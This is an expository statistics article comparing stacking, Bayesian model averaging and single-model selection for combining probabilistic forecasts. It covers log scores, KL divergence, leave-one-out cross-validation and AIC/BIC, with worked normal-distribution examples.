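# Stacking predictive distributions, Bayesian model averaging and single-model selection for combining forecasts

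## How probability forecasts are scored, and what it means for every model to be wrong

A probability forecast assigns a probability, or a probability density, to every value that an uncertain quantity might take. Weather services issue such forecasts for temperature and rain, and economists issue them for inflation and growth. A forecaster often has several statistical models fitted to the same data, each with its own predictive distribution, but the user wants only one distribution. The forecaster can keep the model that looks best and drop the rest (single-model selection). The forecaster can also average the models' distributions, weighting each model by its probability given the data (Bayesian model averaging, or BMA), or look for the mixture that predicts best on data the models were not fitted to (stacking).

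Choosing among these requires a measure of how good a distribution was, but even afterwards nobody sees the true distribution, only one number drawn from it.

### The log score and Kullback–Leibler divergence

A Bayesian model M has unknown parameters θ. After the data y come in, the posterior distribution p(θ | y, M) describes what the analyst believes about them. Averaging the model's forecasts over that posterior gives the predictive density, the density the fitted model assigns to an outcome ỹ not yet seen:

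$$p(\tilde y \mid y, M) = \int p(\tilde y \mid \theta, M)\, p(\theta \mid y, M)\, d\theta .$$

The log score is the natural logarithm of this density at the outcome that occurred. It is measured in nats, and a lead of one nat means that one forecast gave the outcome about 2.72 times the density the other did. Higher scores are better under this sign convention, though Waghmare and Ziegel (2025), in *Proper scoring rules for estimation and forecast evaluation*, note that most recent papers reverse the sign and treat the score as a penalty.

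Gneiting and Raftery (2005), in *Strictly Proper Scoring Rules, Prediction, and Estimation*, show that scoring a forecast by its density at the outcome, rather than by the logarithm of that density, can reward false confidence. Suppose a forecaster believes that the outcome follows a standard normal distribution. Reporting that distribution gives an expected density score of 0.282, but reporting a uniform density between −0.1 and 0.1 gives about 0.398. The log score removes this incentive because the uniform forecast scores minus infinity whenever the outcome misses the interval, which the forecaster expects to happen 92% of the time.

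A scoring rule is proper if no forecast has a higher expected score than the distribution the outcome really comes from. It is strictly proper if every other forecast has a lower one. The log score is strictly proper, and the proof is short. Let q be the true density and p the forecast. The expected log score lost by issuing p instead of q is

$$\int q(y)\log q(y)\,dy - \int q(y)\log p(y)\,dy = \int q(y)\log\frac{q(y)}{p(y)}\,dy = \mathrm{KL}(q\,\|\,p),$$

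the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence of p from q. Since log x never exceeds x − 1, the divergence cannot be negative, and it is zero only when p and q agree. The first term on the left does not involve p at all. Whatever forecast maximises the expected log score therefore also minimises the KL divergence from the truth, and a forecaster can pursue the second aim without knowing q, by collecting log scores.

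A proper scoring rule guarantees only that no forecast has a better expected score than the true distribution. Waghmare and Ziegel point out that different proper rules can rank imperfect forecasts differently, even with unlimited data. When every model is wrong, choosing the log score over another proper rule can therefore change which model ranks best.

In an example from *Using Stacking to Average Bayesian Predictive Distributions* (Yao, Vehtari and colleagues, 2018), the data come from N(3.4,1), the normal distribution with mean 3.4 and variance 1, and the eight candidate models are N(1,1) up to N(8,1). The two nearest candidates, N(3,1) and N(4,1), are enough for most purposes. The KL divergence between two normal distributions with variance 1 is half the squared distance between their means. The average log score is therefore 0.4²/2 = 0.080 nats per observation below the true distribution's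 for N(3,1), and 0.6²/2 = 0.180 below it for N(4,1). The true distribution has an average log score of −1.419, so N(3,1) scores −1.499 and N(4,1) scores −1.599.

### Scores on data the model has not seen

The expected log predictive density (elpd) of a model is the log score it can expect on new data:

$$\mathrm{elpd} = \int q(\tilde y)\,\log p(\tilde y \mid y, M)\, d\tilde y .$$

This figure is for one new observation; some authors sum it over a new data set as large as the old one. In both cases q is unknown, so we have to estimate the integral.

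Scoring a model on the data it was fitted to overestimates how well it will score on new data, because the fit has already adjusted to those points. *Understanding predictive information criteria for Bayesian models* (2013) works this through for a normal model with an unknown mean, a known variance and a non-informative prior. With a variance of 1 and ten observations, the total in-sample score exceeds the expected total on ten new observations by an average of 10/11, or about 0.91 nats. This excess approaches one nat as the sample grows. It also increases with the number of parameters, so comparing in-sample scores tends to favour the more elaborate model.

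Leave-one-out (LOO) cross-validation removes most of this bias. The analyst sets observation i aside, fits the model to the other n − 1 observations (written y₋ᵢ), and records the density that this fit gives to the missing point. Doing so for every observation and adding up the logarithms gives the LOO log score:

$$\mathrm{elpd}_{\mathrm{loo}} = \sum_{i=1}^{n} \log p(y_i \mid y_{-i}, M).$$

In the ten-observation example, the LOO total is instead slightly too low, by 0.05 nats, because each fit uses nine data points rather than ten.

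Doing leave-one-out cross-validation directly means fitting the model n times, which can be slow. Vehtari, Gelman and Gabry (2015), in *Practical Bayesian model evaluation using leave-one-out cross-validation and WAIC*, use only one fit. They take the simulated parameter values from the full posterior and weight each in proportion to 1/p(yᵢ | θ), which cancels the influence that observation i had on the posterior. But a few parameter values under which yᵢ was nearly impossible can receive almost all the weight. So they fit a generalised Pareto distribution, a standard family for describing long tails, to the largest fifth of the weights and replace those weights with smoothed values. If the estimated shape parameter of the tail exceeds 0.7 for some observation, the result may be unreliable, and they advise refitting without that observation, or switching to cross-validation in larger blocks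 or to a more robust model.

None of this matters for N(3,1) and N(4,1), which have no parameters to fit and so give an observation the same density whether or not it was in the data.

### Mixtures of models

A forecaster who does not want to bet on one model can issue a linear pool, a weighted average of the K predictive densities:

$$p_w(y) = \sum_{k=1}^{K} w_k\, p_k(y), \qquad w_k \ge 0, \quad \sum_{k=1}^{K} w_k = 1 .$$

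Krüger (2024), in *A Kernel Score Perspective on Forecast Disagreement and the Linear Pool*, traces the linear pool to a 1961 paper by Stone. BMA and stacking both produce linear pools but calculate the weights differently. Single-model selection is the special case in which one model gets all the weight.

The pool averages its members' densities rather than their point predictions, so its variance is the weighted average of their variances plus the weighted variance of their means. An equal mixture of N(3,1) and N(4,1) has mean 3.5 and variance 1.25. Only weights of 0.6 and 0.4 give a mean of 3.4, and the variance is then 1.24, so no choice of weights reproduces N(3.4,1).

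Even so, pooling comes with a guarantee. The logarithm is a concave function, and Jensen's inequality says that a concave function of an average is at least the average of the function. Applied to the densities at an outcome y, it gives

$$\log \sum_{k} w_k\, p_k(y) \;\ge\; \sum_{k} w_k \log p_k(y).$$

The pool's log score is never below the weighted average of its members' log scores. Krüger (2012), in *Jensen's Inequality and the Success of Linear Prediction Pools*, stresses that this holds for every possible outcome, and therefore in expectation under any true distribution. If the outcome is 5, N(3,1) scores −2.92 and N(4,1) scores −1.42, an average of −2.17, while the equally weighted pool scores −1.91. The pool's score equals the average only when all members with positive weight give the outcome the same density, so any gain comes entirely from their disagreement about that density.

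At that outcome the pool still lost to N(4,1), and it had to. An average of densities cannot exceed the largest of them, so on any single outcome the best member does at least as well as the pool. Over many outcomes, things can turn out differently:

| Forecast | KL divergence from N(3.4,1), nats | Expected log score |
|---|---|---|
| N(3.4,1), the truth | 0 | −1.419 |
| N(3,1) | 0.080 | −1.499 |
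| N(4,1) | 0.180 | −1.599 |
| Equal pool of N(3,1) and N(4,1) | 0.016 | −1.435 |

By Jensen's inequality, the pool loses at most 0.130 nats, the average of the two candidates' losses of 0.080 and 0.180. It actually loses 0.016, a fifth of the better candidate's loss. Outcomes below 3.5, about 54% of them, favour N(3,1), and the rest favour N(4,1). The pool loses less than either model because it avoids the heavy losses each suffers on outcomes that favour the other.

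Such a result is not guaranteed. If the data came from N(3,1), any weight on N(4,1) would worsen the expected score, because the score is strictly proper, and the equal pool would lose 0.111 nats to the correct model. In simulations with autoregressive models, which predict a series from its own past, Krüger found that an equal pool often performed nearly as well as the true model when that model was one of its members.

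A pool can also fail to help when all the models are wrong. Merlise Clyde made this point in the discussion published with the paper by Yao and colleagues, using their eight candidates but changing the true distribution to N(42,1), so that all eight err in the same direction. The best candidate is N(8,1), with a KL divergence of 578 nats from the truth. At any outcome near 42, the other seven have densities many orders of magnitude lower, so giving them weight only lowers the pool's density there. Equal weights would add log 8, or 2.08 nats, to the divergence.

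The pool's log score can fall below member k's by at most −log wₖ, because the pool's density is never less than wₖpₖ(y). For a weight of one half, that limit is 0.69 nats.

### When no candidate is true

Whether a true model is on the list thus decides whether mixing can help in the long run. Bernardo and Smith's 1994 textbook *Bayesian Theory* distinguished three settings, and most later literature has kept their names for them. The 𝓜 in these names is the list of candidates. In the M-closed setting, one of the candidates generated the data, but the analyst does not know which. In the M-complete setting, the true model is not on the list. The analyst can specify it but uses the listed models because they are easier to compute with or to explain. In the M-open setting, the true model is not on the list and the analyst cannot write it down, perhaps for lack of time or expertise, or because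 the process is too complicated.

The distinction between M-complete and M-open depends more on the analyst than on the world. According to *A Cheat Sheet for Bayesian Prediction* (2023), the difference is mainly whether anyone has formulated a model worth believing. *Comparison of Bayesian predictive methods for model selection* (2015) uses a looser version of M-complete, called M-completed, in which the analyst gives up the idea of a true model but still builds a reference model.

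The setting matters in practice because the elpd integral contains the unknown density q, which the analyst must replace with something else. *Bayesian Aggregation* (Yao, 2019) describes two substitutes. In the M-closed and M-complete settings, the analyst replaces q with a believed model and computes expected scores under it. If that model is wrong, the error affects every score and may be impossible to detect or undo. In the M-open setting, the analyst uses the observations themselves as draws from q, as LOO does. This avoids relying on a believed model but adds sampling noise to the scores.

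*Model Averaging and its Use in Economics* (2017) calls M-open the more realistic description of economic modelling but notes that most of the theory assumes M-closed because the mathematics is simpler. Yao and colleagues count the N(3.4,1) example as M-open because the analyst does not know the truth and no candidate matches it. Bertrand Clarke, another discussant, accepted the label for the sake of argument but said that a better list of candidates would have made the problem M-closed.

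Clarke's larger objection was to the assumption that a true model exists. Plenty of data do not plausibly come from any random process, and Clarke proposed reserving "M-open" for those cases, where there is no true probability model. Philip Dawid, in the same discussion, called this the "M-absent" case and regarded it as the most incisive test of a forecasting method. Dawid proposed that forecasters predict each observation from the ones before it and be judged by their accumulated scores, which requires no true distribution. In reply, Yao and colleagues conceded that without a true data-generating mechanism it is unclear what LOO converges to. They added that assuming such a mechanism amounts to assuming that the process is stationary, meaning its statistical behaviour does not change over time, and that results about large samples are therefore provisional.

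If there is no data-generating distribution q, KL divergence and elpd have no meaning, because both are averages over q. The log score can still be computed, since it needs only a forecast and an outcome. Jensen's inequality also still applies, because it holds for each outcome separately. So on any sequence of data, a pool with fixed weights scores at least as high as the weighted average of its members' scores.

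A true distribution does exist in the example with candidates N(3,1) and N(4,1), and the three approaches treat these candidates differently. Single-model selection forecasts with only the candidate that has the better record, which is N(3,1) given enough data. BMA weights each candidate by its prior probability times its marginal likelihood, the density it gives to the whole data set, and the weight on N(3,1) tends to one as data accumulate. Stacking chooses the weights that maximise the mixture's held-out log score, and with enough data it continues to use both candidates.

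## Averaging models by their posterior probability

Bayesian model averaging treats the identity of the true model as one more unknown, on a par with the parameters inside each model. The forecaster gives each candidate a prior probability π_k, usually 1/K (which favours any model that appears on the list twice, unless a "dilution prior" compensates), and updates it by Bayes' theorem:

$$w_k = \frac{\pi_k L_k}{\sum_{j} \pi_j L_j}, \qquad L_k = \int p(\theta \mid M_k)\,p(y \mid \theta, M_k)\,d\theta .$$

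Here w_k is the model's posterior probability, and the integral L_k, also written p(y | M_k), is its marginal likelihood. The ratio of two marginal likelihoods is the Bayes factor, by which the data multiply the prior odds between two models. If one of the candidates did generate the data, probability theory then fixes the forecast:

$$p_{\mathrm{BMA}}(\tilde y \mid y) = \sum_{k} w_k\, p(\tilde y \mid y, M_k).$$

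The forecaster needs no held-out data and no optimisation to obtain it.

### The sense in which BMA is optimal

Suppose we draw a model at random according to the prior probabilities, draw its parameters from that model's prior, and then generate both the data and the next outcome from it. The BMA mixture is then the true distribution of that outcome given the data. Because the log score is strictly proper, no other forecast based on the same data, including one from a single model or from stacking, can have a higher expected score.

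For instance, suppose a fair coin decides whether the data come from N(3,1) or N(4,1). BMA forecasts the first observation by weighting the two distributions equally, and its expected log score is 0.111 nats lower than that of a forecaster who saw the coin. A forecaster who picks one distribution does as well as the one who saw the coin if the pick is right and 0.5 nats worse if it is wrong, for an average loss of 0.25 nats.

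The usual reference for this result is *Bayesian model averaging* by Hoeting, Madigan and colleagues (1999). The result holds on average over the priors on models and parameters, so it does not guarantee that BMA does best for any particular parameter values, or for data that none of the listed models generated. In the discussion of the stacking paper by Yao and colleagues, Bertrand Clarke cited Raftery and Zheng's 2003 study of BMA when he remarked that the method does not routinely perform well despite its optimality.

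People still use BMA when it is doubtful that the candidates include the true model. In *Bayesian model averaging of risk set probabilities using a geometric representation*, Lawler and Shaby (2026) average six parametric models of the joint tail to estimate how likely two fire-weather indices are to reach extreme values together. They argue that selection can pick the wrong model even when the right one is available, and that forecasting as if the choice were certain produces overconfidence. Extreme observations are also too scarce to check any one model properly. But Lawler and Shaby doubt that any existing parametric model captures every important feature of the tail, and in that case BMA's optimality theorem does not apply. The case for hedging across models still holds, but it does not depend on BMA's particular weights.

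### The marginal likelihood as a forecasting record

BMA also has a guarantee that requires no true model. By the chain rule of probability, the marginal likelihood is a product of one-step-ahead predictions:

$$p(y_{1:n} \mid M_k) = \prod_{i=1}^{n} p(y_i \mid y_{1:i-1}, M_k).$$

Its logarithm is therefore the total log score the model would have earned by forecasting each observation from the ones before it. The same holds for BMA itself, if the forecaster updates the weights after every observation. With K equally likely models, its predictions multiply to the average of the K marginal likelihoods, and an average of non-negative numbers is at least 1/K times the largest of them:

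$$p_{\mathrm{BMA}}(y_{1:n}) = \frac{1}{K}\sum_{k} p(y_{1:n} \mid M_k) \;\ge\; \frac{1}{K}\max_k\, p(y_{1:n} \mid M_k).$$

BMA's cumulative log score falls short of the best model's by at most log K, which is 0.69 nats for two models and 2.08 for eight. This bound covers the whole sequence, whatever its length, so the average shortfall per observation shrinks to zero as the sequence grows. By Bayes' theorem, the exact shortfall against model k is log K + log wₖ.

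The proof uses only arithmetic on the densities, so the bound holds for any data, including data that don't come from a probability distribution. Philip Dawid pointed to the theory of "prediction with expert advice", which provides such guarantees, and wondered how well stacking would do by the same standard.

The log K bound limits BMA's loss relative to the best single model, but a pool of models can do better than that model. When the data come from N(3.4,1), the equal-weight pool of N(3,1) and N(4,1) beats N(3,1) by 0.064 nats per observation. Once BMA puts nearly all its weight on N(3,1), it falls behind the pool by about 6.4 nats every hundred observations, even though the bound still holds.

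Fong and Holmes (2019), in *On the marginal likelihood and cross-validation*, connect this forecasting record to leave-one-out (LOO) scores. Let S(p) be the average log density a model gives to a held-out point when p points are held out and the model is fitted to the other n − p, averaged over every possible choice of the p points. They prove that

$$\log p(y_{1:n} \mid M) = \sum_{p=1}^{n} S(p).$$

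For models in which the order of the data does not matter, the chain rule gives the same total in every order, so we can average it over all orders. The term that conditions on n − p observations then averages to S(p).

The LOO log score is n times S(1), and the log marginal likelihood is n times the average of S(1), S(2), up to S(n). LOO measures how well a model predicts from all but one observation, while the marginal likelihood also includes how well it predicts from smaller samples and from no data at all. For N(3,1) and N(4,1) the two totals are equal because these models have no parameters to estimate.

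Fong and Holmes prove that, up to a scale factor, the log predictive density is the only sequential score of its type that gives the same total whatever order the data arrive in, which favours the marginal likelihood. But they also note that a tenth of the terms in the log marginal likelihood come from predictions made with, on average, less than 5% of the available training data. A forecaster who will use a model fitted to all the data may not care how well it predicted with so little.

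### Why the weights concentrate

For the two candidates N(3,1) and N(4,1) with equal prior probabilities, the posterior log odds have a simple form:

$$\log\frac{p(M_{3} \mid y)}{p(M_{4} \mid y)} = \sum_{i=1}^{n}\left(3.5 - y_i\right) = n\,(3.5 - \bar y),$$

where M₃ and M₄ are the models with means 3 and 4. With a sample mean of 3.4, the log odds are 0.1n. N(3,1) has a weight of 0.82 after 15 observations and 0.993 after 50. The increment of 0.1 per observation is the gap between the candidates' KL divergences from the truth, 0.180 − 0.080. Any such gap, however small, adds up as data arrive, and the exponential turns the accumulated difference into a ratio that goes to infinity.

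This would be the right behaviour if N(3,1) were the true model. Minka's (2002) *Bayesian model averaging is not model combination* explains why it is a problem otherwise. BMA assumes that exactly one of the hypotheses generated all the data. Its weights express the forecaster's uncertainty about which one, and more data remove that uncertainty. Minka calls the method "soft model selection".

Minka's example is a classification task with three overlapping circles, in which a point belongs to the class "o" if it lies inside at least two of them. Each circle is a hypothesis about where the class lies. An equal vote among the three classifies every point correctly. But the circles are not quite symmetrically placed, so one has a slightly lower error rate. As the training set grows, BMA moves all the weight to that circle, and accuracy on test data falls. The same would eventually happen with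 error rates of 20% and 19.99%.

Minka does not conclude that Bayesian inference is at fault. A forecaster who thinks a combination of models generated the data can add the combinations to the list of models, with a prior over their weights, and apply BMA to the larger set. In the circles example, this converges to the equal vote.

Replacing the marginal likelihood with another measure of fit does not avoid the problem. *A Divergence-Based Method for Weighting and Averaging Model Predictions* (Vassend, 2026) shows that it affects every scheme that scores each model separately and weights it in proportion to the exponential of its total score.

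### Confident weights on wrong models

The weights of 0.82 and 0.993 assume a sample mean of exactly 3.4. In repeated samples from N(3.4,1), the log odds have mean 0.1n and standard deviation √n, which at n = 50 are 5 and about 7. In about 9% of samples of that size, BMA gives N(4,1), the worse model, a weight above 0.99. If the data came from N(3,1), this would happen in about one sample in 70,000. Posterior probabilities that are trustworthy when one candidate is true can therefore be badly overconfident when none is.

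The problem is most visible when two wrong models are equally good. If the true distribution is instead N(3.5,1), halfway between the candidates, the log odds follow a random walk with no drift, and their standard deviation still grows as √n. The weights therefore tend toward 0 and 1, although a reasonable forecaster might hope for weights near one half. After 100 observations, there is a 65% chance that one model has more than 0.99 of the weight. After 10,000, the chance is 96%, and which model it is depends on the random sample.

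Yang and Zhu (2018), in *The good, the bad, and the ugly*, found that when the candidate models are nearly equally wrong, Bayesian model selection tends to support one with high confidence and reject the others. They offer this as the explanation for the suspiciously high posterior probabilities that biologists had long noticed when inferring evolutionary trees from molecular sequences.

Oelrich, Ding and colleagues (2020), in *When are Bayesian model probabilities overconfident?*, looked for overconfidence in published applications. One was the Smets–Wouters model, a standard macroeconomic model that describes seven time series. Smets and Wouters had compared a base version with eight restricted variants. One variant received a posterior probability of 0.99, but they continued with the base version, which received 0.01. Oelrich and colleagues recomputed the probabilities on 1,000 bootstrap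 data sets, made by resampling blocks of the original series. In 35% of the data sets some model had a probability above 0.99, but it was not always the same one, and five different models reached that level.

The other application used brain scans to infer where speech input enters a network of three regions. With 25 subjects, one region had a probability of 1.00, to two decimals, of being the entry point. When the subjects were resampled, a non-negligible share of the resamples gave conclusive support for a different region.

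Oelrich and colleagues also derived how much the log Bayes factor varies between samples when both models are linear regressions with the same known noise variance σ² and the true noise variance is σ*²:

$$\mathrm{Var}(\log B_{12}) = \frac{\sigma_*^2}{\sigma^2}\,\frac{\lVert \hat\mu_1 - \hat\mu_2 \rVert^2}{\sigma^2} + \frac{\sigma_*^4}{2\sigma^4}\,\lVert H_1 - H_2 \rVert_F^2 .$$

Here μ̂₁ and μ̂₂ are the closest each model can come to the true mean of the data, and H₁ and H₂ are the matrices that turn the data into fitted values. The squared norm of H₁ − H₂ measures the flexibility the two models do not share. Overconfidence is more likely when the models approximate the truth in very different ways, when they are flexible in different directions, or when they underestimate the noise. N(3,1) and N(4,1) have no parameters to fit, so only the first term matters. It equals n, the variance of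 the random walk above.

The formula implies that overconfident weights are most likely when the list of models is small and widely spaced, which is a problem for the common advice to compare a few very different models so as to cover the range of possibilities. Embedding the candidates in a continuous family helps, because every model then has close neighbours. *When are Bayesian model probabilities overconfident?* (2024), a blog post named after the paper, notes that statisticians are usually content with full Bayesian inference for continuous parameters, but that treating discrete models differently is hard to defend in principle, since one can embed discrete models in a continuous space or divide a continuous space into pieces.

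One repair is to compute the posterior probabilities on many bootstrap data sets and average them, as Huggins and Miller (2020) do in *Reproducible Model Selection Using Bagged Posteriors*. They prove that with two models of equal quality, the ordinary posterior probability of either one converges to a random variable that is 0 or 1 with equal probability, while the bagged probability converges to a continuous random variable. When each bootstrap data set is as large as the original, that variable is uniform between 0 and 1. The weights still vary from sample to sample, but there is only a 2% chance that one of the models gets more than 0.99 of the weight. Another repair is SafeBayes, which raises the likelihood to a power below one (Grünwald and van Ommen, 2017, *Inconsistency of Bayesian Inference for Misspecified Linear Models*).

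### Sensitivity to the priors on parameters

A vague prior on a parameter usually has little effect on a model's forecasts once there are data, but it can greatly change the model's weight. Yao and colleagues give the example of a parameter whose estimate probably lies between −1 and 1, with a normal prior centred on zero. The prior is effectively flat over that range whether its standard deviation is 10, 100 or 1,000. Yet each tenfold increase in the standard deviation divides the prior density there, and therefore the marginal likelihood, by about ten.

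We can see what this does by comparing N(3,1) with a more flexible model, N(θ,1), whose unknown mean has the prior N(0,τ²). The flexible model contains the true distribution, N(3.4,1). Its marginal likelihood depends on τ through the density that N(0, τ² + 1/n) gives to the sample mean, which is proportional to 1/τ when τ is large. With equal prior probabilities on the two models and a sample mean of 3.4:

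| Prior standard deviation τ | Estimated θ at n = 15 | BMA weight on N(θ,1) at n = 15 | Observations until its weight exceeds one half |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 3.398 | 0.075 | 55 |
| 100 | 3.400 | 0.0085 | 86 |
| 1,000 | 3.400 | 0.0009 | 117 |

The flexible model makes almost the same forecasts in all three rows, but its weight at n = 15 falls by a factor of almost 90 because of a choice the analyst may have made without much thought. More data eventually correct this, but each extra factor of ten requires about 30 more observations, and nothing limits how wide the prior can be.

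Fong and Holmes found the same effect in a regression with 100 observations from a straight line. They compared a constant, a straight line and a quadratic. With a prior variance of 1 on the slope and curvature coefficients, the log marginal likelihoods were −158.82, −156.26 and −157.80 respectively, so the straight line had a posterior probability of 0.77 if the three models had equal prior probabilities. With a variance of 10,000, they were −158.82, −160.81 and −166.93, and the true model's probability fell to 0.12.

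The penalty comes from the last terms of their cross-validation formula. In the final term, S(n), the model predicts every observation from the prior alone, and the terms just before it use only a handful of data points. A vague prior scores badly in these terms because it spreads its density over values that never occur. Defenders of the marginal likelihood can argue that this penalty is correct if the prior states a real belief, but analysts often choose vague priors to avoid stating one.

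### Intrinsic Bayes factors

If the first few predictions cause the trouble, one can leave them out. A partial Bayes factor uses part of the data as a training sample to turn the prior into a posterior, then computes the marginal likelihood of the remaining data. Berger and Pericchi's intrinsic Bayes factor (1996) averages over many training samples, so the result does not depend on one split. They designed it for improper priors, which do not integrate to one and leave an arbitrary constant in the ordinary Bayes factor. The constant cancels once a training sample has turned the prior into a proper posterior.

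Fong and Holmes arrived at the same formula as the geometric version of this method by dropping the terms of their sum that use the least training data. In their example, the straight line came out ahead under every prior they tried, whether they trained on the first 10%, 50% or 90% of the data.

Luis Pericchi, another discussant of the stacking paper, objected that Yao and colleagues had judged BMA only by Bayes factors computed without resampling. He argued that resampling versions, especially the geometric one, completely change how Bayes factors behave when the true model may not be among the candidates. He also objected that the paper treated prediction as the only aim of statistics, arguing that good explanations matter too.

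Christopher Franck tested the predictive part of this in the same discussion, using the paper's regression example with 15 nested models, the largest of which is true. Franck ran 50 simulations with ten test points each, using training samples of 1, 5 and n − 1 observations. Larger training samples reduced the influence of the prior, but none gave substantially better predictions than ordinary BMA, and training on n − 1 observations made predictions worse in larger data sets.

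The running example shows why training on n − 1 observations is a poor choice. Only one observation is left to compare the models on, so in the geometric version the log odds between N(3,1) and N(4,1) are 0.1 and N(3,1) has a weight of 0.525, however large the sample. In a second example of Franck's, where none of the listed models was true, training on n − 1 observations did best, but only because nearly equal weights happened to work well there. Franck concluded that insensitivity to priors is a "convenient bonus" of stacking and not the main reason it predicts well. Franck's simulation was small and built on a single regression example, so it is weak evidence against intrinsic Bayes factors in general. It also does not address Pericchi's point about explanation.

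Peter Grünwald and Rianne de Heide described another fix, the switch distribution. For two models, it applies BMA to strategies that each forecast with one model until some date and with the other afterward. A simple model can make the forecasts while a flexible one is still learning, so the flexible model's poor start counts less against it. If no candidate is true, however, the weights still end up on the single closest model.

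### Pseudo-BMA and Pseudo-BMA+

Pseudo-BMA replaces the marginal likelihood with the product of a model's LOO densities, an idea that Geisser and Eddy proposed in 1979. The weights are

$$w_k = \frac{\exp(\mathrm{elpd}^{k}_{\mathrm{loo}})}{\sum_{j}\exp(\mathrm{elpd}^{j}_{\mathrm{loo}})} .$$

Every prediction now uses n − 1 observations, so widening a vague prior has almost no effect. The calculation is also easier, since the marginal likelihood is often an intractable integral. Lawler and Shaby argued for BMA but computed Pseudo-BMA, Pseudo-BMA+ and stacking weights instead. The older practice of weighting models by exp(−AIC/2), where AIC is Akaike's information criterion, is closely related, because AIC and LOO agree in large samples for models fitted by maximum likelihood.

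Pseudo-BMA does nothing about concentration. For N(3,1) and N(4,1) its weights are identical to BMA's, 0.82 and 0.993. The LOO total is only an estimate from n observations, and the formula treats it as exact. Yao and colleagues therefore proposed Pseudo-BMA+, which adds the Bayesian bootstrap, a way of asking how the total might have differed with other data. Write zᵢᵏ for model k's LOO log score on observation i. The procedure is as follows:

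1. Draw n random non-negative numbers α₁, …, αₙ that sum to one, from the Dirichlet(1, …, 1) distribution, which makes every such set equally likely.
2. Compute each model's reweighted average score, using the same α for all models, and turn the results into weights:

$$\bar z^{k}_{b} = \sum_{i=1}^{n}\alpha_{i,b}\, z^{k}_{i}, \qquad w_{k,b} = \frac{\exp(n\,\bar z^{k}_{b})}{\sum_{j}\exp(n\,\bar z^{j}_{b})} .$$

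3. Repeat this B times and average: wₖ = (1/B) Σ_b w_{k,b}.

If every α were 1/n, step 2 would reproduce Pseudo-BMA. When a model's lead depends on a few observations, some draws give those observations little weight and the lead disappears, which moves the averaged model weights away from 0 and 1.

In the N(3.4,1) example from Yao and colleagues, Pseudo-BMA gives the same weights as BMA, but Pseudo-BMA+ does not, because its bootstrap step changes the result. The paper states that all three agree. With a sample mean of 3.4 and a sample variance of 1, Pseudo-BMA+ gives N(3,1) a weight of about 0.64 at n = 15 and 0.76 at n = 50. The weight passes 0.99 after 46 observations under BMA and after roughly 540 under Pseudo-BMA+. The chance of a sample that favours N(4,1) also falls below 1% at about 540 observations, so the Pseudo-BMA+ weight better reflects how sure one can be that N(3,1) is the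 better model.

Pseudo-BMA+ still evaluates which single model is better. With enough data, it too gives effectively no weight to N(4,1), even though combining that model with the favored one predicts better. Yao and colleagues recommend Pseudo-BMA+ as an alternative to stacking when computation is a concern, since it requires less, and they use its weights as the starting point for stacking's numerical search.

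## Choosing a single model

With enough data, BMA, Pseudo-BMA and Pseudo-BMA+ all put nearly all their weight on one model. A forecaster who expects this has good practical reasons to pick one model from the start. One model is easier to explain to the people who rely on its forecasts, and when it fails, the analyst can look for the faulty assumption and change it. A pool of eight models means eight sets of code to maintain, and a bad forecast from it may have no single cause. McLatchie and Vehtari (2023), in *Efficient estimation and correction of selection-induced bias with order statistics*, add that a smaller model can make data collection cheaper.

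Selecting a single model loses no accuracy when no mixture would predict better than the best candidate. Stacking then returns a single model too. This happens when one candidate contains the true distribution and there are enough data to estimate its parameters. It can also happen when every candidate is wrong but one is far closer than the rest, as N(8,1) was when the truth was N(42,1).

A mixture's advantage over the best single model can be modest. For data from N(3.4,1), the best pool of N(3,1) and N(4,1) gives outcomes a geometric mean density about 7% higher than N(3,1) does. Choosing a model from a small sample also risks picking the wrong one. N(4,1) scores better than N(3,1) in 35% of samples of 15 observations and in 24% of samples of 50, and choosing it lowers the expected log score by another 0.100 nats per forecast.

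### Prediction or identification

LOO and the marginal likelihood always select the same one of N(3,1) and N(4,1), but they can disagree about models with parameters to fit. Large-sample approximations to the two criteria show how. Write θ̂ for the parameter values that fit the data best and d for the number of parameters. On the log-score scale, the criteria are

$$\mathrm{AIC}:\ \log p(y \mid \hat\theta) - d, \qquad \mathrm{BIC}:\ \log p(y \mid \hat\theta) - \tfrac{d}{2}\log n .$$

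AIC approximates the LOO log score, and BIC, the Bayesian information criterion, approximates the log marginal likelihood. Textbooks usually multiply both criteria by −2. BIC's penalty for each extra parameter grows with the sample size, while AIC's stays fixed.

Suppose the choice is between N(3,1) and N(θ,1), where θ must be estimated, and let z = √n(ȳ − 3). The second model's maximized log-likelihood is higher by z²/2, so AIC selects it when z² exceeds 2 and BIC when z² exceeds log n. If the data come from N(3,1), z is standard normal. AIC then selects the second model in 16% of samples, whatever the sample size, while BIC's error rate falls to zero as n grows. More generally, BIC is consistent, meaning that if some candidates contain the true distribution, the probability that it selects the smallest of them tends to one.

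BIC does worse when the true mean is close to 3 but not equal to it. A forecaster who always estimates the mean loses 1/(2n) nats per forecast on average. The last two columns of the table compare this loss with the loss under each criterion when the true mean is at that criterion's threshold, where the criterion selects N(3,1) about half the time.

| Observations | Needless parameter, AIC | Needless parameter, BIC | Loss at threshold, AIC | Loss at threshold, BIC |
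|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 16% | 3.2% | 1.5 times | 2.8 times |
| 10,000 | 16% | 0.24% | 1.5 times | 5.1 times |
| 1,000,000 | 16% | 0.02% | 1.5 times | 7.4 times |

All these losses shrink as data accumulate, but BIC's shrink more slowly, by a factor that grows like log n. Arlot and Celisse (2009), in *A survey of cross-validation procedures for model selection*, report a 2005 theorem by Yang that no selection rule for regression can be consistent and also achieve the best possible rate for the worst-case loss. *Reconciling Model Selection and Prediction* (2009) notes that BMA with subjectively chosen priors also fails to reach that rate. *Modifications of the BIC for order selection in finite mixture models* (2025) finds the same conflict between consistency and the best rate when choosing the number of components in a mixture.

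The choice therefore depends on how the forecaster thinks the data were generated. According to *Model Selection Techniques* (2018), the debate centres on whether the data come from a model with a fixed, finite number of parameters. If they do, it makes sense to look for the smallest true model. If larger models get closer to the truth but never reach it, there is no true model to find, and AIC and LOO usually predict better. *Bridging AIC and BIC* (2015) gives the example of a time series that no autoregression of finite order describes exactly. Someone who only wants forecasts, and doubts that any candidate is true, has little reason to prefer BIC.

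### Switching as the sample grows

Van Erven, Grünwald and de Rooij (2008), in *Catching Up Faster by Switching Sooner*, trace the slow convergence of Bayesian methods to what they call the catch-up phenomenon. They predicted the text of *The Picture of Dorian Gray* one character at a time with two models. One used only the preceding character, and the other used the preceding two, so it had many more probabilities to learn. The simpler model predicted better for about the first 100,000 characters and built a lead of roughly 40,000 bits (about 28,000 nats). The richer model predicted better after that, but BMA weights models by their whole record, so it kept forecasting like the simpler model until the richer one had made up the deficit, at about 310,000 characters.

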